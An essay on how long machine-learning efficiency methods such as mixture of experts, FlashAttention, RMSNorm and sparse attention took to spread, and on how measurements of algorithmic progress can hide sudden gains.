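Mixture of experts had one of the longest delays of any method now in wide use, and researchers had to remove a series of obstacles. In *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) trained a system of separate networks to tell vowels apart, with each network learning to handle part of the data. Each expert in these early systems was a whole network, according to *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (Fedus, Dean and Zoph, 2022). In 2013 David Eigen and colleagues made experts a component inside a deep network, but they still ran every expert on every input and blended the results, so the method saved no computation.

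Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, ran only a few experts for each word. A small network called a router scores the experts, and softmax turns the scores into weights p_i. The output combines only the chosen set T of top-scoring experts:

y = Σ_{i in T} p_i E_i(x)

Here x is the word's vector and E_i(x) is the output of expert i. Adding experts gives the model more parameters without much more computation per word.

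Making a mixture-of-experts layer fast was harder than writing its formula. GPUs work efficiently on large batches, and dividing a batch among experts leaves each with very little. If a GPU processes 1,024 words and sends each to 4 of 256 experts, an expert receives only 16 on average. Shazeer and colleagues pooled the batches of many GPUs, so with 64 GPUs each expert would get 1,024 words. They made the experts larger so that computation took longer than sending data between machines. They also added a penalty for uneven use, because the router tended to choose the same few experts, which then improved fastest and were chosen even more often.

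In "Outrageously Large Neural Networks" (2017), one mixture-of-experts model slightly beat the best published language model after the same number of passes through the data, using about 6% of the computation per word. It had 4.3 billion parameters, compared with the earlier model's 151 million. But the experts were placed between LSTM layers, and the transformer appeared five months later. Fedus, Dean and Zoph described follow-up work as relatively dormant while researchers concentrated on the transformer. Interest returned when Google researchers put experts into transformers with GShard in 2020 and the Switch Transformer in 2021.

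In *Switch Transformers*, Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021) blamed the slow adoption of mixture-of-experts models on complexity, communication costs and unstable training. They simplified the method by sending each token to a single expert, although earlier researchers had thought the router needed at least two to learn from. They stabilised training by using 32-bit numbers inside the router and faster 16-bit ones elsewhere. Training broke down with 16-bit numbers throughout and was 17% slower with 32-bit numbers throughout. One Switch model reached a target quality in 63 hours, while a larger dense model needed 131 hours on the same hardware.

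Google's chips also required the size of every calculation to be set in advance, so each expert had a fixed number of places for tokens. Extra tokens skipped the expert layer, and empty places wasted computation. *MegaBlocks* (Gale, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) introduced GPU code that let each expert process a different number of tokens, without dropping any. This made training up to 40% faster than with the best existing mixture-of-experts library, and up to 2.4 times as fast as training dense models with a highly optimised system.

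The other problem was running the finished models. All the experts have to be in memory even though each token uses only a few. The blogger lambpetros writes in *What Actually Works* that without suitable software, a mixture-of-experts model can be 3 to 15 times slower than a dense one. Fedus, Dean and Zoph credit the 2022 library DeepSpeed-MoE with a tenfold improvement in running these models. They also report that a Switch model with 1.6 trillion parameters did poorly after further training on reasoning tasks, and that later models did better with fewer, larger experts.

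Google used the method before all of this was in place. Its GLaM model from 2021 outperformed GPT-3 with 49% fewer operations per token. The method spread among openly available models after the releases of Mixtral at the start of 2024 and DeepSeek-V3 that December. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (Raschka, 2025) describes the method as becoming significantly more popular in 2025, when Llama 4 and some of the Qwen3 models also used it.

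The history of mixture of experts is more like that of Watt's engine than hybrid corn, since even the leading user had to wait for better versions. But much of that time went into further inventions, such as routing to a single expert, rather than only scaling up the 1991 idea. The software obstacles also affected models' speed much more than the number of operations they needed.

### FlashAttention, the same calculation with different code

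FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues published in May 2022, is a purer case of software delay because it leaves the mathematics of attention unchanged. For a text of 8,192 tokens, each attention head compares every token with every other and produces about 67 million scores. Ordinary code wrote all these scores to the GPU's main memory, then read them back, which often took longer than the arithmetic. FlashAttention processes the scores in blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory and never stores all of them at once.

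This is possible because the output of attention for one token is a ratio of two sums:

Σ_j exp(s_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Here s_j is the score for token j and v_j is its value vector. A program can add up both sums one block at a time and divide at the end. The result is exact, apart from rounding. lambpetros gives a two- to fourfold speedup for attention and a 10- to 20-fold memory saving on long texts.

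FlashAttention performs the same calculation as standard attention, so a developer does not need a full training run to find out whether it harms a model, but someone does need to write code for the developer's particular chips. Meta's first LLaMA model used part of the FlashAttention code in February 2023, nine months after the paper, and PyTorch, the most widely used software library for AI research, included the first version in March 2023. By lambpetros's account, early users installed the code themselves, PyTorch included the second version in January 2024, and the method was standard by May 2024, two years after the paper.

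FlashAttention barely changes the number of operations that training requires, so it has almost no compute-equivalent gain. It saves time and money by keeping chips busy. The same is true of 13 of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue, all 13 of which are faster ways of doing equivalent calculations. Delays in adopting them can affect trends in the cost of training but can't explain why efficiency measured in FLOP rises smoothly. The innovations could matter indirectly, by making larger models or longer texts practical.

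### Three adoption curves

RMSNorm, rotary position encoding and SwiGLU are small changes that almost every open language model now uses. RMSNorm, from October 2019, divides the values inside a network by their root mean square and skips the step in ordinary layer normalisation that subtracts their average. SwiGLU followed in February 2020. Rotary encoding represents word order by rotating each word's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on its position, so that the attention score between two words reflects how far apart they are. Barnett dates the first version of rotary encoding to February 2021.

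The table counts how many of 53 widely discussed language models used each method, including close variants.

| Release year | Models | RMSNorm | Rotary encoding | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2021 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2022 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2024 | 18 | 15 | 18 | 13 |
| 2025 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 14 |

RMSNorm, SwiGLU and rotary encoding appeared up to 16 months apart, but each went from being used in a minority of new models in 2022 to being used in all of them in 2023. The most likely reason is LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023 with all three. Other developers could copy a combination that clearly worked, along with the code that ran it. LLaMA came 40 months after RMSNorm, 36 months after SwiGLU and 24 months after rotary encoding. Some developers adopted the methods much sooner. For example, GPT-J, an open model from 2021,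 used rotary encoding about three months after it appeared.

These curves are steep, so the delays did little to spread out the gains, which were also small. Even if the separate gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured for rotary encoding and SwiGLU multiplied fully, a developer that adopted both at once would gain only about half a year of progress, assuming a rate of threefold a year.

The sample favours models with public weights or detailed technical reports and leaves out most leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google since 2023, so the counts describe the average open model rather than the frontier. Those companies may have adopted the methods earlier, or used something better. Developers who document their models openly also copy each other more easily, which probably makes the curves steeper than they would be for the whole field. The sample has only five models from 2022,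 so each one changes that year's shares by 20 percentage points.

### A rule of 12, 24 and 36 months

lambpetros proposes a simple rule for how long a method takes to become standard. A change to the model alone takes about 12 months, a change that needs new chip code takes about 24, and one that needs new systems for running the model takes about 36. The reasoning is sensible, since more people have to do more work in the later cases. lambpetros calls the rule a heuristic and states what would refute it, such as a method that needs new chip code but becomes standard in under a year.

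The evidence is one main example for each category. The 12-month example is grouped-query attention, which lets several attention heads share keys and values, although Meta used it two months after its publication in 2023. The 24-month example is FlashAttention. The 36-month example is mixture of experts, counted from the Switch Transformer in January 2021 to its wider use in 2024. The delay would be seven years if counted from Shazeer and colleagues' 2017 paper, and less than one year if counted from the Switch Transformer to Google's GLaM.

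RMSNorm and SwiGLU fit the rule badly. Both change only the model, so they should have taken about a year, but they took more than three years to reach most new open models. Barnett's dates don't fit the rule for the first two categories either. The median lag to Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 is about 28 months both for changes to the model's design and for more efficient ways of doing the same step. The median for methods of spreading training across many chips is about 40 months, which fits better. These lags are upper limits, so the comparison is rough, but engineering difficulty seems to be only one of several influences on the wait. The size of the gain, and whether a respected developer has already shown that the method works, may matter just as much.

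### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than the alternatives. Good ideas that suit other machines may then look like failures, which delays progress. Hooker expects the problem to get worse as companies build chips specialised for today's methods, because departing from those methods becomes more expensive.

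The transformer had the advantage that GPUs were already good at the matrix multiplications it relies on. According to *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), existing hardware speeds up research on methods that suit it, as GPUs did for deep learning, but chips designed for transformers could hold back alternatives such as diffusion models for text.

Hardware doesn't fully determine when a method becomes useful, because people can change both the chips and the methods. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers develop algorithms for future hardware before it is widely available, which also gives manufacturers a reason to build it. Mixture of experts succeeded because researchers adapted it to existing chips. Skipping individual parameters saves operations in theory but often saves little time on a GPU, which processes regular blocks of numbers more efficiently. Fedus, Dean and Zoph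 explain that experts avoid this problem because the model uses or skips whole matrices.

The argument is also hard to test, because nobody knows how a losing method would have performed on chips built for it. State-space models, which read text while updating a memory of fixed size, are a current example. lambpetros found no public state-space model above 7 billion parameters by December 2025, except hybrids that also use attention. One proposed reason is that these models suit GPUs less well, and another is that they are worse at learning from examples in the prompt. If the second reason is right, better chips would not make them competitive.

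When hardware does delay a method, the delay is unlikely to make progress gradual. New chips reach the largest developers at roughly the same time, so a gain that depends on those chips could arrive everywhere within a year or two.

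## What measured trends can and cannot detect

The best-known estimate of algorithmic efficiency would still show steady exponential progress even if a new method gave every large developer a sevenfold efficiency gain in the same month. It comes from fitting an equation to scattered results from many models, and the equation has no term for a sudden gain. Other measurements can show sudden gains, but they cover narrower tasks or shorter periods.

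### Where the eight-month figure comes from

Ho and colleagues began with more than 400 language models that researchers had tested on WikiText (articles from Wikipedia) or the Penn Treebank (mostly newspaper text). For 231 of these they knew the test score, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training text. They took the scaling law L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β and replaced N and D with inflated versions:

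N_eff = N · e^(g(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D · e^(h(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g and h are constants. If h were 0.5, a 2020 model would count as having 12 times as much training text as a 2015 model trained on the same amount. Fitting the equation means finding the constants that best reproduce the 231 scores. Because compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate g + h, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every (ln 2)/(g + h) years.

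The preferred equation in the first version of Ho and colleagues' paper gave a halving time of 8.4 months, while the one in the published version gives 6.1 months. They still summarise their results as about eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 22 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly gain of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

The constants g and h do not depend on the date, so the fitted trend must be smooth. If a decade of progress had all happened on one day in 2017, the fit would still produce a single yearly rate, with larger errors. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their equation cannot give reliable information about short periods. They compared about 90 variants of it by leaving out models and predicting their scores. Variants whose exponents change over time predicted almost as well as the preferred one, so the data can't show whether new methods save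 a constant proportion of compute or, as the small-scale experiments suggest, a larger proportion in larger runs.

Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate of progress changed after a chosen year. When they split the data at the start of 2017, progress was much faster afterwards, but with splits in 2016, 2018, 2019 or 2020 it was only slightly faster. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and warn that the test could miss a smaller one. The 2017 result is suggestive because the transformer was introduced that year, but the data include few models from before 2017. The test also allows only for a lasting change in the rate, not for a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

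### The transformer's place in the fit

To measure the transformer's effect separately, Ho and colleagues multiplied the predicted loss of every transformer by a constant, which they fitted to the data. They estimated that transformers had a loss 4.6% lower than other models with the same number of parameters, amount of data and date. In the fitted equation, ten times as much compute lowers the loss by only about 5%, so a 4.6% reduction corresponds to the 7.2-fold compute-equivalent gain. In the published version, the reduction is 5.4% and the gain is 9.6-fold (90% confidence interval 4.3 to 34.5).

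An advantage of this size is hard to see in individual results. When Ho and colleagues predicted the loss of a model they had left out, the typical error was about 0.22, whereas the transformer's advantage is about 0.14 for a model with a loss of 3. With 103 transformers and 127 other models, the average difference is detectable but its timing is not, because the scatter would look much the same whether the benefit had arrived in one month or over three years. The constant is also the same for a transformer from 2017 and one from 2023, so it cannot show whether the advantage grew.

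Some of the transformer's benefit may be counted in the compute term instead. Ho and colleagues used their main equation, which has no transformer term, to break down the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 transformer. They attributed 79% of it to having more parameters and only 21% to better efficiency. But developers had reason to build larger models partly because the transformer made them practical to train. When a breakthrough leads developers to spend more on compute, the resulting gains can be attributed to the spending.

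### When good methods and large budgets go together

Whitfill (2025) describes the general problem in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*. The fitted equation assumes that all developers in a given year have equally efficient methods, but companies choose the size of their training runs after learning from smaller experiments how good their methods are.

The direction of the error depends on how much data the developers with the best methods choose to use. If they use the most data, the fitted effect of data includes some of the gains from their methods, and the estimate of algorithmic progress is too low. If they use less data because their methods keep them ahead anyway, the estimate is too high.

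Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of progress of 45% a year, using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues collected. The estimated rate was 16.5% a year when better methods went with larger datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when they went with smaller ones (a correlation of −0.5). Whitfill stresses that these figures depend heavily on how much developers are assumed to differ.

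Some evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues' estimate of the rate of progress is too high. Experiments that hold methods fixed give an exponent for data, β, of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. They divide by β to calculate the rate, so Whitfill's first guess is that they overstate it by a factor of nine.

That correction is probably much too large. If the whole rate were divided by nine, required compute would halve every six years, an improvement of 12% a year. In small experiments, newer model designs alone produced faster progress. The two exponents also come from different equations. Ho and colleagues mostly left out E, the error that no model can remove, and a curve without E needs a smaller exponent to fit the same data. The yearly term would shrink too, so the ratio of the two would change much less. Whitfill accepts that the exponents could differ for many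 reasons besides selection.

### Tracking the cheapest way to a fixed target

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, then at OpenAI, measured efficiency gains without fitting an equation. They trained later networks to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, and recorded the compute each one needed. By 2019, the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, an average improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

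The training compute needed to match AlexNet has fallen in steps. GoogLeNet cut it a little over fourfold in 2014, and that record stood for more than two years, until researchers began designing small networks for phones. EfficientNet took the record in 2019. A series like this shows any sudden jump, but a jump isn't necessarily a breakthrough. The record changes only when someone beats it, so GoogLeNet's step includes every useful idea from the two years since AlexNet. The same caution applies to translation, where the 2017 transformer matched a 2014 system with 61 times less compute. That gain reflects everything invented in those three years, including attention.

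Ho and colleagues tried a similar check on language models. The compute required to match Megatron-LM, a large transformer from 2019, had halved every 11.7 months. The compute required to match ALiBi, a later transformer, had halved every 16.6 months. These rates are about 2-fold and 1.7-fold a year, well below the fitted 2.8-fold. One would expect this if part of the fitted trend came from gains that appear only in larger runs, since a fixed target excludes those gains. But few models qualified for either comparison, and Ho and colleagues do not rely on this check.

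Tracking only the models that needed the least training compute can also give a far higher rate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold improvement every year by fitting a line through models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some capability score with less training compute than any earlier model. This estimate includes training after pretraining, which Ho and colleagues exclude, and uses test scores instead of loss. Reasonable methods give such different answers that even the average rate is in doubt, and a curve's exact shape is harder to measure than its slope.

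### Searches for jumps

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has pointed out that the transformer barely changed the trend of scores on the Penn Treebank. This is only weak evidence for gradual progress, because the benchmark has about a million words of training text, too few for the transformer to benefit much from its main strength, learning from huge amounts of data.

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, has searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. Its researchers extended each trend from past data, then calculated how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. By 2020 they had found ten events that put some measure more than a century ahead of its trend. One was the development of nuclear weapons, which increased the energy in a kilogram of explosive. Another 53 events caused smaller but notable jumps.

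The ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018 contained no jump worth ten years of progress, although one in 2008 was worth about four. AlexNet's error rate was not ten years ahead of its trend either, but that trend was based on only two earlier years of the ImageNet competition.

This test is too coarse to show whether AI efficiency rises smoothly. If efficiency triples each year, a new technique would have to cut compute 59,000-fold to be ten years ahead of the trend. The transformer, worth less than two years of progress, would fall far short. The test would miss jumps of that size even if they happened several times a decade and made individual years very different from the average.

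### A contest with almost no adoption lag

Gundlach based an estimate of yearly progress on the nanoGPT speedrun, a model-training race. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants have eight H100 GPUs and must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. The race started from a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Each record comes with its code, so the next contestant can build on it the same day. Nobody has to wait for a large training run, and bigger budgets cannot contribute to the gains.

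Between May 2024 and January 2025, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 2.93 minutes over the first 21 records, a 15-fold speedup from 20 successive improvements.

| Speed-up from one record to the next | Number of steps | Share of the total gain, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1.4-fold | 3 | 40% |
| 1.2- to 1.4-fold | 2 | 19% |
| 1.1- to 1.2-fold | 4 | 17% |
| 1.05- to 1.1-fold | 9 | 22% |
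| Less than 1.05-fold | 2 | 2% |

The median step was 1.09-fold and the largest 1.47-fold, equal to about one month and four months of progress at a threefold yearly rate. Even the largest step combined four changes to the model, so it was not a single invention. Most of the improvement came from training on fewer tokens, not from faster code. The original run needed 10 billion tokens and the three-minute version 0.73 billion, while tokens processed per second rose by only about a tenth.

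Later steps were smaller. By March 2026, 77 records had brought the time down to 1.43 minutes, so the average step after the first 21 records was a little over 1%. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* breaks down one productive period in 2025 into 16 changes that saved between half a second and four seconds each. In June 2026 Wang (2026) announced a record of 77.34 seconds, down from 79.7.

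These sizes fit the rival explanation well, because many small improvements would blend into a trend even if each were adopted immediately.

Progress in the contest was uneven over calendar time, though. No one set a record between early June and early October 2024. Then the record time fell sixfold in under seven weeks. After January 2025 it stayed near three minutes until July. Small improvements produce a steady trend only if they arrive independently. Here they came in bursts, when a few enthusiasts were working on the problem.

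The early surge also drew on existing ideas. Of the 31-fold improvement up to March 2026, methods copied directly from papers or software libraries account for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of earlier work for 3.0, and ideas that contestants invented for 1.6. Rotary position encoding, for example, was already three years old when it helped produce the second record. The contest removed the delay between trying a method and using it, but its start also released a backlog of existing methods all at once.

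A two-year contest is also unlikely to reveal another invention as large as the transformer. If such inventions occur at random about once a decade, a two-year period would contain none 82% of the time. Contestants started with a transformer, and a method that helps only in large runs could not win. Winning methods may also save less at larger sizes. Jordan scaled up the version from 18 October 2024 to 1.5 billion parameters and matched GPT-2 on a test of common sense for $233 instead of $576, a 2.5-fold saving. The records set that day were 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the original small run.

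### Capabilities since 2024

Measurements of the past few years do show changes of pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time
- a combined score on mathematics tests
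- WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the results up to a given date and checked how well each predicted the following months, then did the same from later dates. Unlike Ho and colleagues' equation, one of these curves allowed for a jump. It used one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and another for all other models.

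On the first three measures, the two separate lines predicted best overall, with reasoning models starting from a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the jump in level is less certain than the acceleration. WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for, but it also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

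Capabilities probably accelerated because, over a few months, developers did more reinforcement learning, let models generate long chains of reasoning, and used more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes. Two of the changes involve larger inputs, so the acceleration does not measure algorithmic efficiency. It may also be narrower than it looks, because the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works best.

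A change in the frontier can also come from a single developer. The forum user nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that only OpenAI's models improved faster in 2024, roughly doubling their rate of improvement on ECI. Anthropic's models had a similar doubling in late 2025. The frontier followed whichever company was ahead, so it shows the first doubling clearly and could make the second look like a new acceleration of the whole field.

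### The fall in OpenAI's loss in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found a more dramatic change in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Their data cover 13 models, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models had not trained on. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a breakpoint in February 2026. At those rates, the loss falls as much in six months after the breakpoint as it did in three and a half years before it.

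The shape of the change is less clear than its size. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines that meet at the breakpoint. If the loss had dropped suddenly in March and again in the late summer, with ordinary progress in between, the fit would still show one steep slope. The data cover at most nine months of models after the breakpoint, which is too little to distinguish a couple of jumps from a lasting change in slope.

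Measures of capability do not show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a tentative explanation from METR researchers that models differ in how well they use a longer answer, which affects capability scores but not loss.

The opposite mismatch occurred in 2024. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. The jump in capabilities that Epoch AI found therefore barely shows up in the loss. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, among models with public weights, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rises about half as fast as the best open models improve overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

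To argue that stored-up research caused the steeper trend, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model code-named Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from about March 2026, close to the breakpoint. gw estimates that the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra came another five or six months later, long enough for one or more larger training runs using spare compute. On this account, the steep line connects a few large steps, some of which are increases in compute. A two-year stall would also have flattened the earlier trend, making the sevenfold difference look more dramatic.

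A stall at OpenAI would not explain a similar change at another company, and Anthropic's figures may show one. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) describes an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 with a large drop in loss and markedly greater capability than the company's best public model. This is only one model, though, and the gains may have come simply from more training compute.

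OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the training compute for its 13 models. If compute rose sharply in 2026, that increase could explain most of the break. If it did not, either a new method came into use suddenly or many older ones came into use together.

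## Whether the delays are getting shorter

In the summer of 2026, four developers released large language models with the same new form of attention within five weeks of each other, about nine months after its inventors published it. RMSNorm (2019) and SwiGLU (2020) took about four years to reach the large models of three developers. Delays seem to have shortened since then, but how much depends heavily on which methods one compares and when one stops counting.

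### Methods published since 2023

Many of the recent methods deal with long texts. A transformer stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens as it generates new ones, which takes a lot of memory when the text is long.

- Grouped-query attention lets several attention heads share one set of keys and values.
- Multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values before storing them and expands them again for use.
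- DeepSeek Sparse Attention has a small scoring network that picks out the earlier tokens, usually 2,048 of them, that deserve full attention.
- Gated DeltaNet replaces the growing store with a memory of fixed size. For each new token it looks up what the memory already holds and writes in only the difference, while older contents fade.
- Kimi Delta Attention refines this by letting different parts of the memory fade at different rates, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains.
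- Muon is an optimizer, the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes. It evens out each change so that a few strong directions do not dominate.
- Hyper-connections carry each token's information between layers along several parallel streams instead of one. The manifold-constrained version limits how the streams mix.

For each method, the table shows when its first public version appeared, when the first large model using it appeared, and when a third developer released a large model with it. "Large" means at least 70 billion parameters. The numbers in brackets are months since the first public version. Most of the 2026 dates come from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of model designs.

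| Method | First public version | First large model | Third developer, at the latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 (2) | March 2024 (10) |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 (0) | September 2025 (16) |
| Hyper-connections, any version | September 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 (19) | August 2026 (23) |
| Muon | October 2024 | Kimi K2, July 2025 (9) | April 2026 (18) |
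| Gated DeltaNet | December 2024 | Qwen3-Next, September 2025 (9) | None by late November 2026 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | September 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, September 2025 (0) | August 2026 (11) |
| Kimi Delta Attention | October 2025 | Upstage's Solar, July 2026 (9) | August 2026 (10) |
| Manifold-constrained hyper-connections | December 2025 | DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 (4) | August 2026 (8) |

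The three methods from late 2025 reached a third developer in 8 to 11 months. Three of the four from 2024 took 16 to 23 months. Only Alibaba's Qwen team seems to have used the fourth, Gated DeltaNet, in a large model of its own. But grouped-query attention, the oldest method in the table, took only 10 months.

Sparse attention shows how quickly a popular idea can now spread. Of the 19 large models that Raschka lists for January to April 2026, four used a learned form of it, all from two developers. For August to November, 13 of 24 did, from at least ten developers. If adoption followed a logistic curve through those two shares and eventually reached 100%, it would take about 20 months to rise from 10% to 90%.

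Adoption may never reach 100%. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined 59 model releases and found that attention designs were becoming more diverse. Developers also change their minds. In January 2025, MiniMax built a large model around linear attention, the family that includes Gated DeltaNet. It then returned to ordinary attention, and switched to a sparse design in June 2026.

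Most of these methods mainly reduce the memory or computation needed to run a model on long texts, so we can learn little from their adoption dates about how gains in training efficiency spread. Muon is an exception, because engineers at Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, reported in February 2025 that it needed about half as much training compute as the usual optimizer.

### Why recent lags look short

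A method published in December 2025 cannot have a measured lag of more than a year by November 2026. If it has not spread by then, it is missing from the table. This alone can create a downward trend. Suppose that lags have always been spread evenly between zero and 36 months, with an average of 18. Someone counting today would find the true average among methods published three years ago. Among those published one year ago, they would see only lags of up to 12 months, which average six. The average lag would appear to have fallen by two thirds, even though the true average was still 18 months.

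Some long lags have only just ended. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a design in which the upper half of the network uses stored information from the lower half, which nearly halves the work of reading a prompt. YOCO, a design from May 2024, inspired it. The idea behind YOCO took 28 months to reach a large DeepSeek model, whereas multi-head latent attention, which dates from the same month, was in a large model immediately. A table of DeepSeek's adoptions compiled in August 2026 would have left out YOCO's idea.

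GLM-5.4, which Raschka dates to November 2026, is a more extreme case. It has about 750 billion parameters and runs 28 of its 78 layers twice. Reusing layers goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018, which did badly when Narang and colleagues tested it. The eight years between the Universal Transformer and GLM-5.4 are longer than mixture of experts took to go from Shazeer and colleagues' 2017 paper to wide use.

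Leaving out failures also makes the average lag look shorter. Most published changes to the transformer never reach a large model, so their lags are still growing or will never end. A fairer measure would be the share of all methods published in a given year that several developers adopted within, say, 12 months, but calculating it requires data on failures as well as successes like those listed above.

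Two of the zeros in the table also don't measure how fast DeepSeek works, because the company announced multi-head latent attention and DeepSeek Sparse Attention together with large models that already used them. The table leaves out the time it spent developing and testing them before the announcements. If developers increasingly keep methods private until they have a product, published lags will shrink even if the work takes as long as before. The leading American companies publish so little about their designs that they may have used some of these methods earlier, or rejected them.

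Growth in the number of developers has a similar effect. Suppose each developer waits 24 months on average before adopting a method, with the same chance of adopting in any month. With n developers, the expected time until the third adopts is

24 × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + 1/(n − 2))

The lag until the third adoption is 19 months with five developers and 5 months with fifteen. It falls by nearly three quarters even though no individual developer has become faster.

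### Comparing similar changes

The three fastest recent methods in the table all refine older ones. Kimi Delta Attention modifies Gated DeltaNet, and DeepSeek Sparse Attention follows Native Sparse Attention, which DeepSeek published in February 2025. If we count from the earlier versions and treat the use of any variant as adoption, the third developer adopted the DeltaNet family after 19 months, learned sparse attention after 16, and hyper-connections after 23. Multi-head latent attention took 16 months and Muon took 18, so the apparent speed-up within the table mostly disappears.

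Hyper-connections also show why the wait was longer for the original than for its refinement. The state of a token entering layer l is a small stack of vectors X_l, usually four of them. The layer updates it by

X_{l+1} = B X_l + C F(A X_l)

Here F is the layer's ordinary calculation. A combines the streams into its input, C distributes its output among them, and B mixes the streams with each other. A deep network applies dozens of these mixing steps in a row. If each one amplified a signal by 10%, sixty of them would amplify it about 300-fold. DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that training with the original version often became unstable when the team stacked many layers.

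DeepSeek's *mHC* (2025) fixed the problem by requiring every entry of B to be nonnegative and each row and column to add up to 1, so that mixing cannot amplify the signal. At least part of the 15 months between the two versions therefore went into finding another idea, as with diffusion models. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections seem to have been adopted quickly only because the delay is measured from the fix rather than from the original version.

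The fix may have been more elaborate than necessary. In *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 15 billion parameters with different designs. The loss was 1.678 with the ordinary design, 1.659 with DeepSeek's version, and 1.660 with a version that does not mix the streams. Tencent had already used this last version in a large model in August 2026.

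Among small changes, the delays look shorter for newer ones. RMSNorm, SwiGLU, grouped-query attention and Muon each replace one component and leave the rest of the model alone. The two older changes, RMSNorm and SwiGLU, each took 26 months to reach a model with at least 70 billion parameters (DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 and Google's PaLM in April 2022). Grouped-query attention took two months and Muon took nine. The time until a third developer used the change in a large model also fell, from about four years for the older pair to between 10 and 18 months for the newer pair.

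Part of the reason is that hardly anyone trained models that large in 2020, so the earlier lags include a wait for large training runs in general. Growth in the number of developers probably explains some of the rest. Grouped-query attention also had a head start, because it is a compromise between ordinary attention and the multi-query attention that Shazeer introduced in 2019.

Replacing attention itself still takes much longer. Researchers proposed linear attention for transformers in 2020, but MiniMax's model did not appear until January 2025. It took more than five years for three developers to build large models with some version of the idea. Much of that time went into improving the early versions, which were worse than ordinary attention at recalling details.

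### Two centuries of adoption lags

Outside AI, newer technologies have also spread faster than older ones. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The average lag was about 120 years for steam and motor ships, around 50 for the telephone, about 15 for mobile phones and less than 10 for the internet.

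The newest technologies in that comparison have the same cut-off problem as the newest AI methods. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, so for a technology from the early 1980s they could not directly observe a lag much longer than 20 years. But they had more than a century of data for both ships and the telephone, and the telephone's lag was less than half that of ships, so the long-run decline is unlikely to be just an artefact of the cut-off.

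For AI, the direction of this trend is more relevant than its size. Countries had to build ports, power stations and telephone lines, and many were too poor to do so for decades. AI developers are a small group of well-funded companies that read each other's papers. When the transformer appeared, they were already adopting inventions far faster than countries had adopted most technologies, so their delays had less room to shrink.

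### The spread of reasoning models

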